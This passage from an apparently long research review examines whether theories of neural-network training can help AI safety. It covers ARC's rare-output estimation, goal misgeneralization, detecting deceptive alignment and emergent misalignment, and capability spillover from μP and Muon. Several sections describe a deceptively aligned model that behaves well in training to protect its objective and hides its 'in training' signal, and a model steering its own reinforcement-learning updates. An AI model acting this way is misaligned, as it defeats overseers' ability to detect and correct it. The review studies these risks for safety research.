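3. Apply the nonlinearity. A polynomial series fitted to each neuron's mean and variance gives the new cumulants in terms of the old ones.
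4. Discard the terms that matter little at large width, including nearly all cumulants above order K, and go on to the next layer.
5. Read off the means at the output.

Take one ReLU layer whose neurons receive Gaussian signals with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU removes the negative half, so each output has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, a mean square of ½ and a variance of ½ − 0.159 = 0.341. If two neurons' inputs have covariance c, their outputs have covariance

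c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a random network of width 256, c is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second 0.0003, so for K = 2 the algorithm keeps only the first.

This shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself. Then c = 1, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, an error that does not shrink with width. The algorithm therefore calculates variances exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error in the final estimate no longer fell as the network widened.

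The ReLU outputs are also far from Gaussian, with a skewness of about 1.6. But a neuron in the next layer adds 256 of them with random weights, which reduces the skewness to roughly 0.025 if we ignore correlations between neurons. A little skewness hardly affects the mean but can greatly change the probability of rare events. To first order, a skewness of 0.1 doubles the probability that a signal exceeds its mean by four standard deviations, from about 3 to 6 in 100,000.

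Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and polynomial nonlinearities, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The fastest version of the algorithm needs about 1/n of the time that sampling takes to reach a mean squared error of order 1/n² or less. They also conjecture that for L hidden layers the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio that controls the depth-to-width expansion. Unlike this bound, the error from sampling does not grow with depth.

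### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. With four hidden layers, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With eight, the best versions were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4.

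The algorithms' advantage over sampling is in the number of operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code for the hardware.

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3. They gave third-order propagation about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. For events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695, its relative error stayed below 30%, whereas plain sampling would typically be wrong by ten times the true value. The algorithm beat every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695. Beyond that point, no method was much better than always estimating zero. The closest competitor extrapolated from the first three cumulants, which it estimated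 from samples. This comparison suggests that much of the gain comes from modelling the shape of the tail, and some from calculating the cumulants more accurately than sampling can.

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so developers could also use it for training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare, disastrous event, so the model may never learn to avoid it. Gradient descent on a calculated loss could account for the event even if it never came up in training. ARC hopes that good estimates like this for frontier models would expose deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaves well on every training input. Someone would still have to define the catastrophe formally and choose a distribution of inputs that includes whatever triggers it.

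In a very small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using second-order propagation to calculate the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training that used the same computation per step. They suggest two reasons. The algorithm's guarantees cover only random networks, and training changes the student's weights. The algorithm's errors are also systematic and can build up from step to step, while the random errors of sampling tend to cancel.

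### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some "mechanistic" procedure can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. A mechanistic procedure deduces its answer from that structure instead of generalising from examples, though ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic". The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. ARC also expects that a method able to match sampling in general would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

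Wu and colleagues call a version of this conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* tests the principle on other random problems, including estimating how often all the output neurons of a random one-layer network are active at once and how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. ARC's methods roughly matched or beat sampling on both of these, but fell short on random permanents, a type of sum over permutations. The successes support the principle only for random problems with a lot of symmetry.

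### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activations of the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. When it announced the contest, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

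The first phase used 32-layer networks of width 256, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a test in which the advantage of third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to an unstable 1.3 at depth 32. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a successful approach that replaces random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set of directions. The approach scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference.

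Cumulants were still useful as a supplement to sampling. One team in the census calculated the average activations of a middle layer analytically, measured how far its samples deviated from them, and corrected the final estimate accordingly. This improved the sampler by a factor of 2.39. The census covers only published methods, and the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

For the second phase, the organisers chose networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' four-layer experiments. If their conjecture is right, the bound on the third-order error is 512 times lower than in the first phase. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, however, their third-order algorithm would need about four times the contest's budget, so entrants need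 a version that uses less computation. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weights second-order propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%, and reports a score about 25% better than its baseline. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

The first phase shows that known methods are far from satisfying the matching sampling principle for deep networks, even when the weights are random. This doesn't refute the principle, which is only that a suitable procedure exists.

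### From random to trained networks

Training makes the problem harder because it coordinates the weights. The cumulants that the algorithm discards are small in a random network, but a few high-order ones may be essential in a trained network. Suppose ten activations are random, each +1 or −1, except that their product is always +1. Any nine of them are independent, so their dependence appears only in a tenth-order cumulant. A full table of tenth-order cumulants for a layer of width 256 has about 10²⁴ entries, too many to track.

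As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice about which high-order cumulants to track. A second algorithm would update this advice at every training step, starting from the random network, where no advice is needed. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which the results on random networks are part of the base case and the second algorithm would provide the inductive step. ARC does not have this second algorithm yet. One idea is to find a more structured distribution that the trained weights could plausibly have come from, but ARC doubts that this works as stated.

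In 2024, before Wu and colleagues' paper, ARC tried other methods on trained language models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. A "catastrophe" meant that the model ranked a particular, randomly chosen token as the most likely next one. Hilton reports that these events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and that each method was limited to about 100,000 runs.

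The best method that used the model's internal activations split each final hidden state into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part to turn n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this bias. Importance sampling does not require understanding how the network computes its answer, though ARC's versions did use gradients to choose the inputs. Hilton hopes future methods will make more use of the intermediate layers, since the splitting method used only the last layer.

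ARC's *AlgZoo* goes to the opposite extreme, with trained networks of 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
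| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into a few regions and applies a linear rule in each. Its errors fall in thin wedges between its decision boundary and the line where the two inputs are equal. ARC calculated the size of these wedges from the weights in a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

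A similar analysis of the 432-weight network would have to cover too many regions. ARC identified what several of its neurons compute, including one that tracks the largest number so far, but most of the others are densely connected and remain unexplained. ARC has posed a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says that a solution would be a major breakthrough.

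## Whether aggregate statistics can reveal a system's objectives

ARC's estimates require a person to define the catastrophe, and the other theories also require people to specify which objectives to look for. Sceptics conclude that the statistics of training cannot reveal what a trained system pursues. They point out that the theories have no variable for an objective, that networks with the same statistics can behave differently, that objectives depend on the content of the data, and that a system may behave well only because it is in training.

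### A missing variable

These theories describe networks through losses, kernels, overlaps and learning coefficients. None of these quantities represents a system's objectives, so the theories can hardly predict what those objectives are. The closest thing to an objective in any of the theories is the task that a solvable attention model infers from its prompt, which lasts only as long as the prompt.

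One reply is that an objective could be a collective property of many weights that nobody has yet worked out how to calculate. Temperature, similarly, appears only in an average over many molecules.

This shows that the missing variable does not rule out finding objectives from aggregate statistics, but temperature had two advantages. Scientists had thermometers long before they had a molecular theory, so they knew which number the average had to match. Temperature also predicts which way heat will flow between two bodies, whatever they are made of. Researchers would need a comparable instrument and law for objectives, so that they could measure an objective in some situations and use it to predict behaviour in quite different ones. There may be no such variable. If a network follows different rules in different kinds of situation, a preference measured in one kind will not carry over to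 others.

Simon and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They divide the study of deep learning into a physics (learning mechanics), a biology (mechanistic interpretability) and a psychology (the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals). In their view, the biology connects the other two, and researchers will probably need all three.

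The division is sensible, but it means that even a complete physics of training would not include goals. The value of that physics for alignment then depends on the connections between levels. Physicists can calculate the strength of a chemical bond, and chemists use such results to work out how a drug attaches to a protein. For large models, nobody has a comparable calculation from training statistics to a circuit, or from a circuit to a goal.

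It is harder to answer the objection in the Alignment Forum review of April 2026 that learning mechanics cannot be used to audit a particular network. An auditor has to judge one network, and a theory of typical networks describes only the properties that network shares with nearly all others trained the same way. Experiments can test whether objectives are among these shared properties.

### Same training, different behaviour

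In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." A model that only checks for shared words gets these pairs wrong. The 100 models' accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

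D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with nearly the same error on data like the training data. One of their examples is an epidemic in which early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early data therefore determine only the difference between β and 1/D. For instance, β = 0.5 with D = 10 and β = 0.9 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.4 per day, but infections peak at 48% of the population in the first case and 12% in the second.

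They also solved a neural network in the limit of infinite size. Its N hidden neurons have random, frozen weights, and only the output weights are trained, on n examples with d inputs each. As N, n and d go to infinity in fixed proportions, the error on ordinary inputs self-averages, meaning that any two random draws of the hidden weights give indistinguishable errors. Yet the two trained functions are about as close to unrelated as functions with that error can be. For each network, there is a small shift that, when applied to every input, roughly triples that network's error but hardly affects the others. A theory can therefore predict the loss of every network correctly even though their responses to a new situation depend on the random seed.

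These experiments concern errors rather than goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals more directly by training more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which suggested that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although they differed only in their random seeds. Most were still skilled at reaching objects.

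The main cause was the way computers encode colour. Yellow on a screen is red plus green light, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. When the choice was between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel does not explain everything.

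Some preferences were also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so an auditor who tested only the other 511 would not have found this preference.

### Does an objective self-average?

If a fraction p of training runs adopt the intended rule and score 1, while the rest adopt another rule and score 0, the variance of the scores divided by their squared mean is (1 − p)/p. When p is one half, this ratio is 1 regardless of network size, so the objective does not self-average. The mean score is then one half, which is not the score of any individual run.

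A magnet that cools below its critical temperature becomes magnetised either up or down at random, so the average magnetisation over many such magnets is zero. Theory can predict how strong the magnetisation will be and how a weak external field changes the odds of each direction. A theory of training could similarly predict the odds of each objective without predicting which one a particular network will have. That would help a developer choose training data, but an auditor would still have to examine the network to find out its objective.

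The best evidence for this picture comes from an experiment on learning grammar. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 random seeds. For "the dog who hasn't eaten has slept", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "has", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first one, "hasn't". The training questions fit both rules, and every run scored 100% on similar questions. On questions where the rules gave different answers, the runs that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0%, while others kept switching between the rules during training. When the data contained a mixture of sentence types, some settled runs learned the correct rule and others the simpler one, depending on the seed.

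Larger models might vary less between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models, then trained them further with 80 different seeds. The models with 0.5 billion weights fell into two clusters, one that could answer multiple-choice questions in the right format and one that could not. The models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the same data, consistently scored around or above random guessing. In smaller synthetic tasks, the probability that a run succeeded rose gradually with model size, even where a typical run's score jumped.

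*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in Pythia language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds for each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at each of the 160-million-weight and 410-million-weight sizes. Even with ten successes out of ten, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

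These skills lower the loss, so training pushes every run towards them. When two rules earn the same reward, training does not push runs towards the same rule in this way. Larger models also do not always vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. After removing the noise from a finite test set, the estimated variance in accuracy between runs was about 100 times as great for the larger version.

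Width could make an objective self-average. Suppose the rich agent has equally large features for the coin and the end of the level, and each feature has m neurons with random initial weights. If the two features always agree in training, all the neurons grow by the same factor, so the ratio between the two features' shares of the output stays at its random starting value. That ratio typically differs from 1 by about 2/√m, which is 20% for 100 neurons per feature and 2% for 10,000. With a fixed dataset and infinite width, every seed leads to the same compromise between the two features.

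D'Amour and colleagues let the dataset grow with the width, and in their limit models trained from different seeds still disagree. Large models train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, so their pretraining probably resembles this second limit more closely. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may be closer to the first. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores varied moderately between five fine-tuning runs with different seeds, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that measures of cognitive bias varied moderately, but that their patterns were stable after averaging over three seeds. Averages over many prompts hide differences on particular ones, so these results are weak evidence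 that whole dispositions self-average.

### The content of the data

A system's objectives depend on the content of its data, which these theories model only crudely. Many results about infinite width hold for almost any dataset. Mean-field theory takes the data distribution as an input, but its equations are the same for sensible text and for noise. A critic can fairly say that the theory turns one distribution into another without helping us understand either.

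Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. They note that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, but they consider finding those statistics an open problem. If an objective also depends on a few statistics, a theory could predict it without modelling the data in full.

In grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, two coarse statistics of the training data largely determined how models generalised. The researchers kept the training questions the same and varied a second task, in which the model only had to copy statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like the one in "the dog who hasn't eaten has slept", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule for questions. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. The second statistic, the number of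 different sentence structures in the data, affected whether models learned a general rule at all or memorised individual patterns. But the researchers drew on decades of linguistics to decide which statistics to vary, and nobody has comparable guidance for the goals of a language model.

In games, changing a single training setting can change what an agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which agents collect shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

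Human descriptions of the data can also miss the statistic that matters. In the original maze, the agent saw a reduced image in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. Describing the task as "colour or shape" would omit this difference. A theory that starts from the raw numbers could have an advantage here.

Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned fine-tuned language models on the same 24 questions. Models fine-tuned from the same original model tended to keep relatively high alignment scores on the same questions, but the patterns were not identical. Both the original model and the fine-tuning data therefore seem to matter, so statistics of the fine-tuning data alone are not enough, and a theory would need a compact description of both.

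### A system that behaves well because it is in training

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in order to protect its own objective. Its outputs, loss and reward in training could be the same as an aligned model's, in which case more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two. A theory that predicts only these quantities could not distinguish them either.

Internal statistics could still differ, because the strategic model has to compute something the aligned one does not. A ReLU neuron that never fires on any training input receives zero gradient, so gradient descent cannot have trained it. The components a strategic model uses to work out that it should behave well must therefore have been active during training.

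The activation that encodes whether a model is in training may be hard to detect. If the model classifies every training input as training, this activation is constant across the training data. If it does vary, it may be one of 4,096 directions of similar size and account for only 0.02% of the variation in the layer. Researchers would need inputs that the model classifies as not training, and these may be hard to construct for a capable model.

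Some evidence suggests that internal statistics can separate models that look alike from outside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues by whether a path of low loss connected their weights. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the models by whether they used syntax or only shared words. However, the method does not identify which group used syntax, and none of these models was concealing anything.

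Some researchers doubt that a system's intelligence matters to this kind of theory. They think the order in which a network learns features under a given optimizer is unlikely to depend on how intelligent the resulting system is. They also reject the argument that a model has too many weights to understand, because the useful quantities probably describe the network at a much coarser scale than single weights.

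This view is plausible for the laws of training, because gradient descent applies the same update rule whatever the network computes. But in reinforcement learning, the training data include the model's own outputs, so a model that anticipates how those outputs will train it could influence what it learns. The update rule would still hold, but predicting the result would require predicting the model's outputs first. A law that holds for every system also cannot, by itself, distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs to the wall.

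### Definitions and tests for interpretability

Learning mechanics could also help indirectly, by giving interpretability researchers better definitions and tests. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that these researchers often make without proof:

- Linear representability: a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.
- Locality: a feature or circuit occupies a particular part of the network.
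- Sparsity: a feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

If one of these assumptions fails, a search for a goal-related feature could find nothing even in a model that has the goal. A theory of training could show when each assumption holds. The solution for word vectors is an early example, because it uses how often words occur together to derive the directions that a model learns.

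Experiments already show why locality needs a careful definition. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first saved version of a model that could do a task into the version saved just before it. No single head explained the sudden improvement, so searching for one responsible component would have been misleading. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement.

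Theory can also help explain how mechanisms form. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on a synthetic task with a known correct attention pattern. Each sudden drop in the loss occurred when the model learned one row of that pattern. In the case they examined closely, the attention of two heads narrowed sharply at the same moment. Models trained from different random seeds learned the rows in different orders, so a theory would have to predict the probability of each order.

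Better tests may be the most immediate benefit. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers held one subspace, a small set of directions, out of the model's activations, but was 27.5% when they held out a random subspace of the same dimension. This makes the first subspace a good candidate for an internal variable that represents a disposition.

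The random subspace is a weak control. On average, k random directions out of n capture only k/n of the squared length of any vector, which is 0.2% for 10 directions out of 5,000. Removing them should have almost no effect, even if the other subspace mattered only because it carried a large share of the activations. A stricter control would remove an unrelated subspace that carries an equal share. The model's answers did stay coherent, which supports the finding because it shows that holding out the subspace did not simply break the model.

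A single number may also not be enough to describe emergent misalignment. The usual account is that fine-tuning gives more weight to a bad persona that the model learned in pretraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also changes how the model represents personas in general.

This indirect route is more realistic than reading objectives directly from training statistics, because people supply the meanings that the theory lacks. It is still mostly a plan. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among the problems they expect theorists to solve in the next decade.

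### What would count as a bridge

An order parameter for an objective would connect the theory directly to objectives. Researchers would need to be able to measure it in a trained network, predict it from the data and training settings before training, and check the prediction in held-out situations.

The maze experiments show what the measurement could look like. An agent on its way to one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time by accident. Reaching one object first in 80% of levels therefore counts as a full preference for it. If p is the share of levels in which the agent reaches the first object first, then

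m = (p − 0.5)/0.3

is about 1 for a full preference for the first object, 0 for no preference and −1 for a full preference for the second. Researchers would have to measure skill separately, for instance by the number of steps an agent takes, because an agent that wandered at random would also have m near 0. They would also have to measure m in several quite different kinds of situation to show that it reflects an objective rather than a local habit.

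The theory should predict how m is distributed over runs, since its average can be misleading. If it predicts that 70% of runs will adopt a rule, 50 runs can test this to within about 6.5 percentage points. Training a large model that many times is expensive, but a few runs are enough to detect large effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward under different framings, with four or five runs per framing. The misalignment scores for one framing did not overlap with those for two others, so in this case the framing made more difference than the seed.

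Existing work provides separate parts of this connection. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents ignored the coin as its placement in training became more varied. This is the right kind of curve, but they did not predict it. The kernel, salience and free-energy calculations predict similar curves, but they need the feature sizes or the learning coefficients as inputs.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, call for theories that predict which behaviours post-training will amplify. They asked two families of language models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, with 100 different wordings. The original models' answers varied greatly with the wording. After fine-tuning on example responses, each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers for every wording, and that distribution was close to one the original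 model had produced for some wording. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid that crystallises around a seed. But they identified the seed by finding the original distribution closest to the fine-tuned model's answers, so they could not have named it beforehand. The experiment also concerned random choices, which are very different from objectives.

Researchers could already test a prediction of the theory in a modest experiment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find a yellow line on a black background. The red and green channels were equally bright, and the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red and preferring green. In the earlier calculation for a salient proxy, a signal's contribution is proportional to the square of its strength, so if the green channel were half as bright as the red one, red would supply 80% of the output and green 20%. Researchers could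 publish a forecast of the agents' preferences and then train 100 agents at about 40 minutes each on a graphics processor, or less than 70 hours in total. The forecast might well fail, because agents that preferred the red line lost some of their skill and those that preferred the green one did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls caused this difference, so the theory would probably need statistics of the whole image.

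Researchers cannot use behaviour to measure the objectives of a system that recognises tests. The order parameter would then have to be internal, like the persona subspace. They could validate it on models deliberately trained to have different objectives but behave identically in training.

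## Whether this research advances capabilities more than safety

A theory of training can help developers build stronger models even if it never predicts a model's objective. When safety research makes AI systems more capable, the effect is called capability spillover. The best-documented spillover from physics-style theories is a modest reduction in the compute needed for tuning. Their documented safety benefit is even smaller, so the debate is mostly about what the theories might do later.

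### Cheaper tuning

Under default settings, the best learning rate changes with model size. According to EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, developers tuned models such as GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and Chinchilla by hand at great expense. With the maximal-update rules (μP), developers can reuse a learning rate found on a small model when they train a larger one.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, collect evidence that developers do this. It varies in strength:

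- Several developers who publish their recipes, including Cohere and the Falcon team, have used variants of μP.
- Meta trained Llama 4 with an internal method called MetaP. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), MetaP sets a learning rate for each layer, and the settings transfer across width, depth, batch size and amount of text. Meta does not explain where the method came from.
- Configuration files for the Grok-2 model suggest that its developers used μP.
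- The GPT-4 report cites a μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote, but a citation doesn't show that GPT-4 used the method.

In *Tensor Programs V*, the original demonstration, tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining, and the resulting 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 performed about as well as the published 13-billion-weight version. Training the larger model on the same text would take nearly twice the computation, so these figures imply a saving of up to 45%. This is an upper estimate because the new model also encoded word positions differently, and on one test it did worse than a rerun with the original settings.

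*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner figure. Blake Bordelon, Cengiz Pehlevan and Boris Hanin, whose theories appeared in earlier sections, worked on the paper with the chip company Cerebras. Its method uses the 1/L factor for deep networks described earlier, which keeps every layer learning features. Models with 1.9 billion weights needed 11.8% less computation than under μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4% less with 179 layers.

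We can use the refitted version of Hoffmann's formula from earlier to convert the 11.8% saving into a change in loss. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, spending the saved computation on more weights and text would lower the loss by less than 0.004 nats.

### How much of this needed theory

The Alignment Forum review of April 2026 argues that academic theory of this kind has had little practical use for language models. Its author makes an exception for rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate, but adds that developers could find these rules by experiment or derive them from toy models. The author also reports that engineers had not found the theories useful.

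Several experiments support this view. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. In their fit, it is proportional to

N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as much text therefore calls for a learning rate 55% lower. On models with 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted rule gave clearly better results than μP.

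If Zhou and colleagues tried all seven of their learning rates at all four sizes, fitting the formula took about nine tenths as much computation as the final 12-billion-weight run. But a developer can reuse the formula for many later models.

Other ways of scaling the weights can also work. *Tensor Programs V* argued that only μP allows learning rates to transfer, but *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* tested four parametrizations on tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, and found that all four could transfer their settings. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) found that in models of user behaviour, μP reduced the drift in the best learning rate from a factor of five to a factor of two, but the default initialization gave a lower loss at every size.

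Even where μP works, the theory may not explain why. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) identified four differences between μP and the default for transformers and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Zhou and colleagues found no gain from giving that layer its own rate, so this simpler rule may depend on the setup.

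Kosson and colleagues found that μP's central assumption, that updates line up closely with a layer's inputs, holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the pace of learning similar across widths, and μP's main effect is like that of a warmup, an initial period of lower learning rates. The formal theory also lags behind practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of learning-rate transfer across widths, and that proof covers only linear networks.

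Theory still deserves some credit. Developers had trained large models for years before anyone proposed μP, and Kalra and Barkeshli could test its parts because theorists had already written them down. Theory also gives developers a starting point for new architectures. For instance, *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for a form of attention in which several query heads share keys and values. But developers still need to tune. According to *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), the Falcon-H1 model has 35 extensively tuned μP multipliers.

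### Compute, optimizers and data

Scaling laws have probably saved developers more computation than μP has. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes the same computation as training a model four times as large on a quarter of the text. By the refitted formula, the larger model's loss is about 0.02 nats higher, and a model with a better balance of size and text would reach that higher loss with 54% of the computation. But Hoffmann and colleagues obtained the formula by fitting curves to training runs. The theories try to explain why its exponents have the values they do, and developers can use the formula without that explanation.

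The largest recent efficiency gain may come from Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of updates across directions. If s is the strength of an update in one direction, the version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) repeatedly replaces s with a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. Ten repetitions raise a strength of 0.01 to almost exactly 1. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model because training converged faster and was more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon to each attention head separately and cites GLM 5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this helps.

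Estimates of the saving differ widely. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer reaches a given loss with 48% to 52% of the computation that AdamW, the usual choice, needs. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon needs only 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. Muon also does more work per step. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as with Adam. If pretraining steps took 1.2 times as long, halving their number would save 40% of the time, while 10% to 15% fewer steps would save none.

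The October 2026 benchmark *When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when the two had equal training time. Optimizer steps took up more than half of the training time with the reference version of Muon, so a faster implementation could change the second result.

Simon and colleagues count Muon among the optimizers that theory has motivated. But Muon is only loosely connected to the theories in earlier sections, and DeepSeek cites results to justify choosing it. The whole saving is therefore hard to count as spillover from physics-style theory.

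The evidence of spillover is even weaker for data selection. Simon and colleagues mention attribution methods based on the neural tangent kernel, but they list predictive tools for designing datasets as a goal. Meta selected data for Llama 4 without such a theory. It used earlier Llama models to identify easy fine-tuning examples, then removed more than half of the data for one model and 95% for the largest.

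Theory also reaches companies through researchers. Maissam Barkeshli, for example, is a physicist at the University of Maryland who also works at Meta Superintelligence Labs. This one affiliation and a few joint papers show that the transfer happens, but not how much the theory contributes to company models.

If the review is right, these theories have done little to advance capabilities and have had little practical benefit. This weakens the case for treating the work as dangerous and equally weakens the case for funding it as safety research, since none of the theories has yet produced a working audit of a deployed model. Whether to fund it then depends on forecasts for particular kinds of work. Learning-rate transfer, which already has industrial users, and rare-output estimation, which has a direct safety purpose, are useful cases to compare.

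### Publish, prioritise or withhold

Some researchers favour open publication because they think safety depends on understanding. Simon and colleagues argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. Imbue, which supports their work, adds that engineering networks more deterministically would make AI systems "harder to monopolize".

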